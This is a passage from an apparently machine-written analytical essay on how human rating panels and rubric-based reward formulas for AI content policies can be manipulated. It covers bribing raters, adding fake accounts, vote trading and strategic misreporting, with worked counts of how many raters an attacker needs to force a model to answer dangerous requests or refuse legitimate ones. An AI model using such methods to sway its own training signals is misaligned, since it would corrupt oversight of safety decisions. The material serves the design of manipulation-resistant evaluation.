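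|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 25 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 50 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

If everyone votes honestly, *a* gets 51 votes, *b* gets 76 and *d* gets 75. The model answers, as 51 of the 101 raters think it should. If the other 50 vote no on everything, *b* falls to 26 votes and *d* to 25, and the model refuses, so the minority overrules an honest majority. The majority could prevent this by voting yes on everything, so the harm falls on raters who keep answering the questions as asked.

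### Converting raters who would have voted honestly

Interested raters may not share the panel's aims. To see how much influence they have, suppose an outsider wants a particular verdict and can persuade or pay raters to vote as instructed. Slavkovik describes the general problem, known as bribery, as finding the smallest number of people who must change their judgments. Bribery is constructive if the aim is to get a judgment accepted and destructive if it is to keep one from being accepted.

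The calculation assumes that there are 101 raters, that the policy is "answer only if both premises hold", and that a proposition passes only if it gets more yes votes than no votes. It also assumes that the attacker knows how everyone would vote and can convert anyone, and that everyone else votes honestly. These assumptions favor the attacker, so the results are the minimum number of raters the attacker must convert.

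| | Yes-yes | Yes-no | No-yes | No-no | Accept *a* | Accept *b* | Accept the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile 1 | 60 | 10 | 15 | 16 | 70 | 75 | 60 |
| Profile 2 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 26 | 60 | 45 | 30 |

In Profile 1, the model answers under both rules. To get a refusal under verdict-based voting, an attacker must convert 10 raters, which lowers support for the verdict from 60 to 50. Under premise-based voting, the attacker must convert 20, because although only one premise has to fail, the weaker one, *a*, has 70 supporters.

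In Profile 2, the model refuses under both rules. Under verdict-based voting, an attacker who wants it to answer must convert 21 raters to raise support for the verdict from 30 to 51. Under premise-based voting, six are enough, because *a* already passes and *b* has 45 votes. Premise-based voting therefore makes it harder for a rival to get the model to refuse legitimate requests, but much easier for someone to get it to answer dangerous ones.

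These profiles are typical because every rater who accepts the verdict must accept every premise. Therefore, if *V* raters accept the verdict, each premise has at least *V* supporters.

**Forcing a refusal is never easier under premise-based voting.** The attacker must remove *V* − 50 votes for the verdict under verdict-based voting, or bring some premise down to 50 votes under premise-based voting. Each premise starts with at least *V* votes, and converting a rater removes at most one vote from it, so bringing a premise down to 50 takes at least *V* − 50 conversions.

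**Forcing an answer never takes more raters under premise-based voting than under verdict-based voting.** Under verdict-based voting, the attacker must convert 51 − *V* raters who would have voted no. Under premise-based voting, getting those same raters to vote yes on every premise is enough, because each premise then has at least 51 yes votes and the model answers. The attacker often needs fewer, because some raters who reject the verdict already support the premise that is failing.

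The difference between the rules comes entirely from raters who accept some premises and reject others. It equals the 10 raters who accept *a* but not *b* in Profile 1, and the 15 who accept *b* but not *a* in Profile 2. With more premises there are usually more such raters. Suppose a policy has ten premises and a different group of 10 raters rejects each one, so that only one of the 101 raters accepts them all. An attacker who wants an answer must convert 50 raters under verdict-based voting but none under premise-based voting, since each premise already passes by 91 votes to 10.

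If the other raters vote strategically, the difference shrinks. Suppose that the 15 raters in Profile 2 who accept only *b* are outcome-oriented and vote against it. Support for *b* drops from 45 to 30, and the attacker needs 21 conversions, as under verdict-based voting. So false votes by outcome-oriented raters can protect the panel from someone who wants a dangerous request answered. In Profile 1, they can make the panel easier to manipulate. If all the raters who reject the verdict vote no on both premises, each premise has 60 supporters, and an attacker can force a refusal with 10 conversions instead of 20.

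An attacker may also have to rely on interested raters who happen to be on the panel already, and some of them would have voted the desired way anyway. If they are a random sample of the panel, the average numbers needed are higher:

| | Verdict-based voting | Premise-based voting |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in Profile 1, chosen raters | 10 | 20 |
| Refusal in Profile 1, random raters | About 17 | About 29 |
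| Answer in Profile 2, chosen raters | 21 | 6 |
| Answer in Profile 2, random raters | About 30 | About 11 |

A developer could make dangerous answers harder to force by raising the threshold for each premise to two thirds, or 68 votes. An attacker in Profile 2 would then need 23 conversions instead of six. But the higher threshold would also make refusals easier to force. In Profile 1, where *a* has 70 supporters, three conversions would be enough.

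The same asymmetry appears when raters make honest mistakes. *Binary Collective Choice with Multiple Premises* (Miyashita, 2017) finds that when every premise must hold for a yes, voting on the premises is better at avoiding a false no, and voting on the verdict is better at avoiding a false yes. Honest errors and manipulation therefore both give a developer who mainly fears harmful answers a reason to ask for the verdict directly, and one who mainly fears needless refusals a reason to ask about the premises.

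An attacker may find it too hard to work out which raters to bribe. *Complexity of Manipulation and Bribery in Premise-Based Judgment Aggregation with Simple Formulas* (Bredereck and Luo, 2024) studies panels whose votes on premises settle many conclusions at once. Even if each conclusion only states that at least one of two premises holds, the bribery problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. But if the number of raters the attacker can bribe is fixed in advance, the problem becomes tractable.

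Other ways of combining judgments lead to harder problems. The Kemeny rule, for example, picks the consistent set of judgments that disagrees least with the ballots overall. *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (de Haan, 2016) shows that bribery under this rule belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder still. *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Manipulation and Bribery in Judgment Aggregation*, by Conati, Niskanen and colleagues, extends the result to four more rules. But these results describe the worst case, and Conati and colleagues also wrote a program that solves instances built from standard voting datasets. With one verdict and two premises, as in the profiles above, the attacker needs only a few subtractions.

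### When one premise is enough

Some policies require only one of their premises to hold. A developer might let a model discuss a drug's lethal dose if the user is a verified clinician or if the information is already on the package leaflet. Anyone who accepts either premise must accept the verdict, so each premise has at most as many supporters as the verdict. This reverses the two earlier conclusions. Premise-based voting never makes a refusal harder to force or an answer easier to force.

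For example, reversing every yes and no in Profile 2 gives 26 yes-yes raters, 15 yes-no, 30 no-yes and 30 no-no. The verdict has 71 supporters, *a* has 41 and *b* has 56, so the model answers under both rules. An attacker needs 21 conversions to force a refusal under verdict-based voting but only 6 under premise-based voting, because *b* is the only premise that passes. Reversing Profile 1 in the same way gives a panel that refuses, and an attacker needs 10 conversions to force an answer under verdict-based voting and 20 under premise-based voting.

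In general, premise-based voting helps an attacker who wants the verdict that requires every premise to come out a certain way. The wording of a form can obscure which verdict that is. Under the policy "Block the response if it is inaccurate or harmful," a response gets through only if it is judged both accurate and harmless. Premise-based voting therefore makes it easier for an attacker to get a bad response through, even though the policy is worded with "or."

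*Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice* proves that premise-based voting is always more permissive than conclusion-based voting only when the verdict requires every premise, and always stricter only when one premise is enough. Many policies fit neither pattern. For a policy such as "*a*, and either *b* or *d*", neither rule is always more permissive, so a developer would have to use the panel's actual votes to work out how many raters an attacker needs.

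### Adding fake raters

On a public platform, an attacker may find it easier to create accounts than to convert real people. *The Impact of a Coalition* (2022) lists adding votes as a separate problem from bribery, under the name "control". The calculation changes because the original votes stay in place. Converting a rater takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, while a fake rater only adds a vote to one side. The attacker therefore needs about twice as many:

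| | Verdict-based voting | Premise-based voting |
|---|---|---|
| Profile 1, fake raters needed to force a refusal | 19 | 39 |
| Profile 2, fake raters needed to force an answer | 42 | 12 |

In Profile 1, for example, 19 fake no votes turn a 60 to 41 result into a 60 to 60 tie, and ties count as rejection. If ties counted as acceptance, each number in the refusal row would rise by one and each number in the answer row would fall by one. As before, all 101 original raters vote honestly, and the platform detects none of the fake accounts.

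Fake raters also simplify the attacker's planning. An attacker who converts people has to find raters who reject the failing premises, while a fake rater can vote yes on all of them, so the number of fake raters needed to force an answer depends only on the premise furthest behind.

If raters give scores, the number of raters an attacker needs also depends on how the developer combines the scores. Suppose all 101 raters give a premise six points out of ten, and it passes if the combined score is above five. If the developer takes the average, an attacker can make the premise fail by persuading 17 raters to give it zero. If the developer takes the median, the attacker needs 51. Dietrich and List (2026) also show that the median is non-manipulable when raters score a single quantity, while a rater who thinks an average is too low can raise it by exaggerating. But medians of linked quantities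 can contradict one another, just as majority votes can, so a developer who uses the median must still choose between voting on premises and voting on the verdict.

### Groups that trade votes

Under verdict-based voting, outcome-oriented raters have no reason to lie about a single request, even as a group. The only raters who could help change the result by switching sides already like it. But raters who judge several requests can make deals with each other.

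Botan, Novaro and Endriss (2016), in *Group Manipulation in Judgment Aggregation*, give an example with five voters and three propositions. Here the propositions are that the model should answer each of three unrelated requests:

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rater 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rater 4 | No | No | No |
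| Rater 5 | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | No |

Each of the first three raters agrees with the panel about only one of the three requests. If all three vote yes on everything, every request passes by three votes to two. Each of them has then voted against their own view on one request, but agrees with the panel about the remaining two because the other two raters did the same.

Two raters cannot both gain by lying together if they weigh every proposition equally and the rule is independent and monotonic, the two conditions that Theorem 1 requires for protection against a single rater. They gain nothing by lying about propositions on which they agree. Where they disagree, one loses whatever the other wins, so they cannot both come out ahead. Botan and colleagues prove this for rules that treat all propositions alike and favor neither a proposition nor its negation.

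When a panel has more than three raters and the propositions are logically independent, three raters acting together can manipulate any rule that sets the same threshold for every proposition, except trivial rules that accept or reject everything. This includes majority voting and the supermajority rules that are safe against one rater. In a panel of exactly three, majority voting is safe but unanimity is not. If each rater rejects a different request, unanimity approves none of them, and all three raters gain by agreeing to vote yes on everything.

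Two raters may be enough to change a verdict if they care about different things. Suppose Rater 1 mostly wants the model to answer one request, Rater 2 mostly wants it to answer another, and each mildly opposes answering the other's request. If each request is one vote short, both raters gain by exchanging votes. Botan and colleagues acknowledge that their result about pairs depends on raters who simply count agreements. Logical links between the propositions also limit their other results, since raters have fewer opportunities to trade when some of the necessary ballots would be inconsistent. Their theorems also don't cover premise-based voting, which treats the verdict differently from the premises.

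Such deals are fragile because each rater can gain by breaking them. If the other two vote yes on everything, Rater 1 would do better to vote honestly, since Request 1 would then fail while Requests 2 and 3 passed, as Rater 1 wants. But if Raters 1 and 2 both voted honestly, only Request 3 would pass, and Rater 3 would disagree with the panel about all three requests. A rater who expects this would refuse the deal. Botan and colleagues prove that the same independent and monotonic rules are safe against manipulation by groups of any size if members can break their promises. A member's false vote matters only where it helps to produce a result that the member dislikes, so switching back to an honest ballot always leaves that member better off.

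That protection disappears if the members can check how the others voted, or if someone pays them only after seeing their ballots. A developer can make deals harder to enforce by keeping individual ballots secret and assigning raters to requests at random, so that the same raters are seldom grouped together twice. Neither measure does much against one person who controls many accounts, because that person doesn't need anyone else to keep a promise.

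Outcome-oriented raters who want a refusal under premise-based voting don't need to coordinate. In the panel where each premise passes by 71 votes to 30, the 21 raters who defeat *a* each cast the ballot that is best for them whatever the others do. If exactly 21 misreport, any one of them who votes honestly instead brings back the answer they oppose. Secret ballots and random assignment therefore offer little protection against this kind of misreporting.

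## What a manipulating rater must know, and why well-meaning raters may also misreport

Rater 3 can easily find a useful lie about the cleaning-products request because there are only two premises and two other raters. With a long list of premises, a complicated connection rule or secret ballots, a rater might not be able to tell which lie would help. This difficulty protects a panel less than one might hope. Raters who don't want to manipulate the outcome can also have a reason to misreport.

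### Working out which lie helps

Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, ask how hard it is to compute whether a rater who knows every other ballot can gain by lying. They assume that the rater wants to minimize the Hamming distance between the group's judgments and the rater's own, which is the number of propositions on which the two differ. Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021), in *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, call this the most common assumption about preferences in the field.

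For Rater 3, the distances are:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | Distance from Rater 3's own judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 3's own judgments | No | Yes | No | 0 |
| Result if Rater 3 is honest | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Result if Rater 3 votes no on *b* | Yes | No | No | 2 |

The lie gets Rater 3 the verdict they want but moves the panel's finding on *b* away from their own, so a Rater 3 with these preferences has no reason to tell it. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Strategyproof judgment aggregation under partial information*, prove that such a rater never has a reason to lie when the verdict requires every premise, or when one premise is enough. A lie can only move the panel's findings on the premises away from the rater's own. It must change at least one of those findings to change the verdict, so the rater loses at least as much as they gain. The same argument works for any rule that connects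 the premises to a single verdict.

It fails if one premise counts toward several verdicts. Suppose the findings on *a* and *b* also determine whether the model may answer a follow-up question. If everyone reports honestly, the result now differs from Rater 3's judgments on *a* and on both verdicts, a distance of three. Rater 3 therefore lies about *b*, which reduces the distance to two.

Endriss and colleagues use the same imbalance to prove that manipulating premise-based voting is NP-complete. This means that a successful lie is easy to check, but finding out whether one exists is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof starts from the best-known problem of this kind, SAT, which asks whether some combination of true and false makes a logical formula φ true. It turns φ into a rating task for three raters:

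1. The premises are the *m* variables of φ and two more, *q₁* and *q₂*. The verdict is "*q₁*, or both φ and *q₂*", and it appears on the agenda in *m* + 2 equivalent wordings.
2. Raters 1 and 2 both reject *q₁* and disagree about every other premise. The third rater therefore decides every premise except *q₁*.
3. The third rater accepts *q₁*, and so accepts the verdict in all its wordings. An honest ballot loses *q₁* and every wording, which gives a distance of *m* + 3.
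4. To win the verdict, the third rater must accept *q₂* and give answers on the variables that make φ true. Even if all those answers are lies, the distance is at most *m* + 2.

The rater can therefore gain exactly when some combination makes φ true. A quick way to decide whether the rater can gain would also give a quick way to solve SAT.

This gives a developer little protection, because the difficulty comes entirely from φ. To find the lie, the rater must know whether any set of findings could satisfy that part of the policy. A developer who has written a usable policy can normally describe a request that satisfies it, and a rater can copy the answers from that description. Rating forms are also short, and a computer can quickly try all 1,024 ballots that ten premises allow. If the policy requires every premise, an outcome-oriented rater who wants a refusal can simply vote no on everything.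 Endriss and colleagues themselves warn against relying too much on such results for practical protection.

Other rules are harder to manipulate in theory. De Haan proves that under the Kemeny rule, which minimizes the total Hamming distance from the ballots, manipulation by one rater is as hard as bribery, even if the rater weighs every proposition equally. Checking whether a proposed lie works can require solving an NP-complete problem. But the developer faces a similar difficulty, since computing the result from honest ballots is also intractable, as Endriss and colleagues show.

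Neither of them has this difficulty in a small panel. When the cleaning-products raters are honest, their three ballots tie under the Kemeny rule, each with a total distance of four. If the developer breaks the tie by drawing lots, the model answers one time in three. If Rater 3 instead votes no on everything, Rater 2's ballot wins outright with a total distance of three, and the model always refuses.

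Endriss and colleagues assume only that P and NP differ, which is still an open question. None of these proofs, including de Haan's, depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the stronger assumption that 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, takes exponential time.

### Hiding the other votes

Raters seldom know every other ballot. In Terzopoulou and Endriss's model, each rater therefore considers every combination of ballots that fits what the rater knows. A rater lies only if lying gives a better result in at least one of these cases and a worse result in none. Under this assumption, hiding ballots from raters never makes a strategy-proof rule manipulable.

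Hiding the votes doesn't deter outcome-oriented raters, whose all-no ballot is safe whatever the others do, but it can deter raters who put the verdict first and also care about the premises. Suppose that, between two results with the same verdict, Rater 3 prefers the one that agrees with them on more premises. If Rater 3 knows the other ballots, they vote no on *b* because it wins them the verdict. If the votes are hidden, Rater 3 votes honestly, because Raters 1 and 2 might both have rejected *a* and split on *b*. The model would then refuse anyway, and lying would only make the majority reject *b*, which Rater 3 accepts.

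Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that hiding the votes on any two premises protects premise-based voting from such raters, however many premises there are. With three raters and ten premises, the other two raters can vote in 1,048,576 ways. A rater who sees their votes on eight premises has only 16 possibilities left to consider, and still doesn't lie. Hiding the votes on only one premise isn't enough. If Rater 3 knew that *a* had passed, a lie about *b* would carry no risk, because it would change the finding on *b* only when it also changed the verdict.

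This result depends on the rater being extremely cautious, however. Suppose Rater 3 thinks that each of the others accepts *a* with a probability of 80%, independently of each other and of their views on *b*. Since Rater 3 votes against *a*, it passes only if both others accept it, which has a probability of 64%. A lie that changes the finding on *b* therefore has a 64% chance of changing the verdict too. On average, Rater 3 gains by lying if the verdict matters to them more than about 1.6 times as much as the finding on *b*. A rater who put the verdict first would lie even if the chance of changing it were much lower. Raters who judge similar requests for weeks can also learn how their colleagues tend to vote, even if every ballot is secret.

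Hiding votes can protect a different rule from manipulation. Under the plurality rule, the panel adopts whichever complete ballot the most raters submit. Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that in panels of eight or more, raters who know nothing about the other ballots have no safe lie under this rule, as long as they prefer results closer to their own judgments. The rule is also consistent, settles every proposition and has no dictator, so the impossibility that Dietrich and List proved for fully informed raters does not extend to these raters. But if a form has ten premises, perhaps no two raters will submit the same ballot, and the tie-breaking rule will then choose among all the ballots.

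### Hiding the rule or dividing the premises

Keeping the connection rule secret instead would give a developer only limited protection, because a rater just needs to know which answers count toward a refusal. If a yes on any premise can only help the case for answering, voting no on everything remains the safest way to get a refusal, whatever the exact rule is. A question's wording usually shows which answer favors refusal. For example, a rater can guess that a yes to "this would help a poisoner" counts against answering. Mixing questions where yes favors answering with questions where yes favors refusal only forces the rater to read each one.

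Keeping the rule secret would hinder a manipulating rater if the direction in which to misreport depended on the other findings, but content policies seldom work like this. In an example from De Clippel and Eliaz, a country should expand its military if it faces a threat from the north or from the south, but not if it faces both, because it couldn't defend itself against a coordinated attack. Someone who wants the expansion can't tell how to vote on the northern threat without knowing the finding on the southern one.

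Hiding from raters which verdict their answers contribute to is more promising, at least for factual premises. A rater who is asked only whether two chemicals give off a toxic gas when mixed may not know which request the answer will affect. But a rater can't judge whether a request has a legitimate purpose without reading it, and reading it reveals which verdict the answer will affect.

The developer can also give each rater only one premise to judge. Rater 3 wants a refusal because the user's phrasing seems suspicious. If Rater 3 judges only *b*, and the form shows the information requested but not the user's words, Rater 3 never forms that suspicion and has no reason to vote falsely on *b*. Splitting the premises removes the motive to misreport that arises when a rater accepts one premise and rejects another. It also prevents a rater from choosing the premise where a false vote would most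 affect the outcome.

It does not remove a motive the rater already had. A rater who thinks models answer too many questions about poisons can guess the purpose of a question about toxic gas, and can still block the answer with a false no on *b*. Raters with a personal interest in the outcome need to know even less, since a marketer who sees the product's name knows which answer to give.

Splitting also leaves fewer votes on each premise. In Profile 2, 45 of 101 raters accept *b*, so an attacker who wants the model to answer must convert six others. If the developer instead splits 102 raters into two panels of 51 with the same proportions, about 23 raters on the panel judging *b* accept it, and converting three others is enough. An attacker who can't control which raters judge which premise would have to recruit about six to get three on that panel, so random assignment roughly cancels this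 advantage.

The loss of accuracy is more serious. If each rater is right 70% of the time, eleven raters who judge both premises get both right with a probability of 85.0%, while two panels of five, each judging one premise, do so with a probability of 70.0%. The developer can recover the difference by hiring twice as many people and asking each half as many questions. This seems worthwhile for premises that raters can judge out of context, because it removes one motive to lie.

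### When everyone wants the correct verdict

Raters who all want the same thing may still misreport. Bozbay (2015), in *Truth-tracking judgment aggregation over interconnected issues*, traces this observation to a 1996 paper by Austen-Smith and Banks. A rater's vote matters only when it is decisive, and its being decisive is evidence about what the other raters saw.

Suppose nine raters vote directly on the verdict, and the model answers only if at least seven say yes. Half of all requests deserve an answer. Each rater's impression is right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and all of them consider a wrong answer and a wrong refusal equally bad. One rater's impression is that the model should refuse. If the others vote honestly, that rater can reason as follows:

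1. The vote matters only if exactly six of the other eight raters say yes.
2. In that case, six raters have a favorable impression and three, including this one, have an unfavorable one.
3. The three unfavorable impressions cancel three of the favorable ones. The remaining three make it 93% likely that the model should answer.
4. In the only case where the vote matters, yes is therefore the better vote, although the rater's own impression favors no.

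If everyone with an unfavorable impression always voted yes, the votes would carry no information and this reasoning would fail. In equilibrium, such raters vote yes only some of the time, about 31% in this example. Calculating the results for both kinds of voting gives:

| | Honest votes | Equilibrium votes |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers a request that deserves it | 46% | 72% |
| Model answers a request it should refuse | 0.4% | 11% |
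| Verdict is correct | 73% | 81% |

The misreporting makes the panel more accurate, because a threshold of seven is too strict for people who consider harmful answers and needless refusals equally bad. But a developer may have chosen seven because it fears harmful answers more, and raters who don't share this fear then undo much of the protection without any bad intent. The rater in the example would report honestly only if they considered a harmful answer at least 13 times as bad as a needless refusal.

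Dietrich and List's theorem classifies this rule as strategy-proof for outcome-oriented raters, who want the panel to adopt their own verdict. The raters here instead treat their own impression as one piece of evidence among nine, so the theorem does not apply to them. De Clippel and Eliaz draw the same contrast with Dietrich and List. Whether direct verdict votes are honest therefore depends on whether raters want the panel to adopt their own verdict or the correct one.

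Premise-based voting has the same problem. In the cleaning-products panel, suppose each rater is right 70% of the time about each premise and each premise is true half the time. Rater 2 accepts *a*, rejects *b* and wants the model to do the right thing. Rater 2's vote on *a* affects the verdict only if Raters 1 and 3 disagree about *a* and both accept *b*. Two of the three raters then believe each premise, so each premise has a 70% chance of being true, and there is a 49% chance that both are. Refusing is therefore slightly better than answering, and Rater 2 should vote against *a* despite believing it. In a panel of eleven, the chance that both premises are true rises to 62%, so a rater in this position should vote honestly on *a*.

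### Choosing a rule that rewards honesty

A developer could respond by looking for a rule under which honest votes already lead to the best verdict. Raters with a common aim would then have no reason to misreport. *Judgment aggregation in search for the truth* (Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters, 2014) studies two issues that don't constrain each other, such as *a* and *b*. Bozbay reports that such a rule always exists in that setting. It is sometimes, but not always, a quota rule, which gives each issue its own threshold.

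Separate thresholds don't work for the cleaning-products panel. With the same numbers, the best rule for three honest ballots is to answer only if both premises pass and at least one of them passes unanimously. This rule raises the chance of a correct verdict only from 80.7% to 80.9%, but it removes Rater 2's reason to misreport.

The right rule depends on facts the developer may not know. If the raters were right 75% of the time instead of 70%, ordinary majority votes on the premises would be best for this panel. The best rule changes at about 71%, and few developers can measure their raters' accuracy that precisely. De Clippel and Eliaz raise the same objection to quota rules. When a quota rule makes honest voting efficient, its thresholds are unique, and the designer would have to change the rule whenever the circumstances changed.

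The problem is worse when the issues are linked. Suppose raters judge whether an answer is accurate and whether it needs a correction. An inaccurate answer always needs one, while an accurate answer might need one because it leaves out important context. Bozbay shows that if raters want both findings to be right, no rule makes honest voting efficient. If they care only about the resulting action, such a rule exists in rare cases, and it accepts both propositions only when every rater does. The obstacle is that a rater may see signs that the answer is inaccurate and also signs that it needs no correction. No consistent ballot can report both, so the panel loses useful information.

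### Keeping the rule and comparing the results

De Clippel and Eliaz take the voting rule as given and ask how well strategic raters with a common aim can do under it. In one of their examples, premise-based voting does better than verdict-based voting. Three raters judge three premises, and the verdict is yes if at least two premises hold. When only the first and third hold, each rater notices both half the time and just one of them otherwise. In every other situation the raters see the truth.

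If these raters vote on the verdict, their best strategy is for anyone who has noticed only the first or only the third premise to vote yes one time in five, and the panel is then wrong 17.2% of the time. If they vote honestly on the premises, the panel is wrong 12.5% of the time, because a rater who has noticed only one premise can still contribute that evidence.

In large panels the difference nearly always disappears. When raters are right 70% of the time on each of two premises, only 49% of them honestly vote yes on a request that deserves an answer. If raters who reject at least one premise still vote yes one time in five, about 59% of the panel votes yes when both premises are true, and at most 37% does when either is false. A large panel that misreports this way almost always reaches the correct verdict, while one that votes honestly does not.

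De Clippel and Eliaz prove that something similar is possible for almost every pattern of evidence. Verdict-based and premise-based voting both have equilibria in which the chance of error falls toward zero as the panel grows. The exceptions require unusual evidence. In their example, one situation that calls for a no always produces a share of yes votes between the shares in two situations that call for a yes, so a vote on the verdict can't separate it from both, though votes on the individual premises can.

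These results describe what raters could achieve, not what they will do. To misreport at the right rate, raters must know how accurate their colleagues are and how often requests deserve an answer, and must expect everyone else to follow the same strategy. A rater who misjudges any of these can make the panel's decisions worse while trying to improve them. The results also assume that each rater's evidence is independent once the facts are fixed, so they guarantee nothing for a large panel of raters who share a blind spot.

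## How rubric-based AI training combines ratings of reasons

The theorems describe a panel that votes on each premise and derives the verdict from the majority answers. Developers increasingly ask about premises but rarely have a panel vote on them. In most rubric-based training, one judge, usually a language model, checks a response against each criterion, and a formula turns the answers into a reward. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the formula is most often a weighted sum. Using one judge and a formula instead of a panel vote changes who can misreport and how much they gain by it.

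*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) traces a wider shift in how language models are evaluated, from single overall scores to explicit criteria. One reason for the shift is that people can't tell from a single score why it was given, which is close to Pettit's argument for premise-based voting.

### Who writes the criteria and who judges them

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, such as a ban on financial advice. A paid rater saw one rule, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and then reported whether it had. The researchers trained a reward model on these reports to estimate the probability that a response broke a given rule. They trained a second reward model on overall verdicts, in which raters picked the best of several responses. In reinforcement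 learning, Sparrow's reward added the preference score to the mean of the rule scores, along with automatic checks for validity and brevity. The two kinds of rating could conflict. Glaese and colleagues suspect that raters who had never done the rule task sometimes preferred a response without noticing that it broke a rule.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used a model to grade responses against yes-or-no propositions, for instance that a response contains a short apology or judgmental language. The grader model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The researchers' policy ranks the combinations: a polite refusal is best for a request the model should refuse, a refusal that scolds the user is worse, and forbidden content is worst. The researchers then fit weights so that a weighted sum of the probabilities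 reproduces this ranking. They add this sum to the score of a reward model trained on people's comparisons of helpfulness, so overall verdicts still affect the reward. On a combined measure of avoiding unsafe answers and avoiding needless refusals, the resulting model scored 97.1, against 91.7 for one trained on people's safety ratings.

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical conversations, uses criteria written by physicians. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians worked on the benchmark, which contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. A grader based on GPT-4.1 judges the responses, according to TechRound. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains, and the grader decides only whether the response meets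 it. Penalties can push a conversation's score below zero. In *HealthBench Professional*, a successor from 2026, three or more physicians write each rubric and resolve their disagreements over several rounds.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model write the criteria too. It used a reference answer to produce 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and labeled each by importance. Essential criteria counted 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, while avoiding a known pitfall counted 0.9. A smaller model judged the responses.

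The closest match to the cleaning-products policy is Meta's *AdvancedIF* benchmark (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). Hired experts wrote up to 20 criteria for each prompt, and a response passes only if it meets every one.

| Scheme | Who writes the criteria | Who judges them | How the answers combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | Researchers | Paid raters, then a reward model trained on their answers | Mean over the rules, added to a preference score |
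| Rule-based rewards | Researchers | A language model | Sum with fitted weights, added to a helpfulness score |
| HealthBench | Physicians | A language model | Points added and subtracted |
| Gunjal and colleagues | A language model | A language model | Weighted sum, or one score for the whole rubric |
| He and colleagues | Hired experts | A language model | Pass only if every criterion holds |

A rater who answers one question at a time doesn't need to know any of these formulas. Sparrow's raters had to understand only a single rule, which the researchers kept short enough to read on its own. By contrast, the people who gave Mu and colleagues safety ratings for comparison scored each response overall from 1 to 7, and their guidelines told them how to weigh the reasons. Keeping the formula secret from raters who answer single questions would again add little protection, because they can tell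 from the question which answer counts against a response.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) starts from reasons that people write themselves. In one example, a user complains about a "flurk" in a "glooben", and two responses politely ask what this means. The annotator chose the longer one and wrote that the other sounded dismissive, though an outsider might have guessed that the extra detail decided it. A language model rewrites such reasons as general principles, software groups similar ones, and the researchers keep those that best predict which responses annotators chose. Because the principles are selected this way and not by vote, a false reason probably has little effect unless it also fits other people's choices.

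### Averages and majorities

None of the schemes in the table has a panel vote on every criterion for each response. If a developer used such a panel, the danger of false answers would depend heavily on whether the developer averaged the votes or took majorities.

Suppose *n* raters judge a list of criteria whose weights add up to 1. Write *xᵢⱼ* = 1 if rater *i* accepts criterion *j* and 0 otherwise, and *wⱼ* for the criterion's weight. Then

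(1/n) Σᵢ (Σⱼ wⱼ xᵢⱼ) = Σⱼ wⱼ ((1/n) Σᵢ xᵢⱼ).

The left side is the average of the raters' total scores. The right side is the weighted sum of the shares of raters who accept each criterion. Both add up the same terms, so deciding by reasons and deciding by overall scores give the same result, and the discursive dilemma can't arise. A rater's total can change by at most 1, so one rater can move the average by at most 1/n.

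Taking a majority on each criterion before applying the weights breaks this equality. Here are ten raters and three criteria, with ties counting as failure:

| Criterion | Weight | Yes votes | Points from averaging | Points from majorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.63 | 0.80 |

One rater accepts criteria 1 and 3, so their honest score is 0.7. If they vote no on every criterion instead, the average score falls by 0.07, to 0.56. If a majority vote decides each criterion, the same switch leaves criterion 1 with only five yes votes, so it fails and the score falls by 0.5, to 0.30.

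A false report sometimes does less damage under majority voting than under averaging. If the same rater had misreported only criterion 3, the majority result would not have changed, because that criterion was already failing. Suppose that each of the other nine raters independently accepts criterion 1 with a probability of 70%. The rater's vote then decides the criterion 17% of the time, so a false "no" lowers the response's score by 0.086 points on average, compared with 0.05 under averaging. If the others accept it with a probability of 90%, the expected loss under majority voting is below 0.004, so a false report matters less than under averaging when nearly everyone agrees on a criterion, but can matter more when raters are divided.

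Averages have the opposite weakness, since every rater can always move them a little. The rater who thinks the response deserves 0.7 can raise the average from 0.63 to 0.66 by falsely accepting criterion 2. A group's influence grows in proportion to its size, without the sharp thresholds of the 101-rater panels, so three raters out of ten can move the average by at most 0.3.

A small shift in the score can still have a large effect on training. In the experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the training method normalized their rewards within the group. This usually means subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. With that method, if seven responses tie and a false rating lowers the eighth, the normalized rewards are the same whether the rating lowers it by 0.07 or 0.5. The 1/n limit on the score therefore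 limits the effect on training only when the responses already differ clearly.

Having graders return probabilities may do little to soften close calls. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) reports that in practice confident judgments end up near 0 or 1, so scores built from probabilities behave much like scores built from yes-or-no answers.

### Cut-offs and vetoes

A developer often needs a decision as well as a score, for example whether to keep a response as training data. A cut-off brings back the discursive dilemma even if the developer averages. Suppose that three raters use the same weights and a response needs 0.6 to pass:

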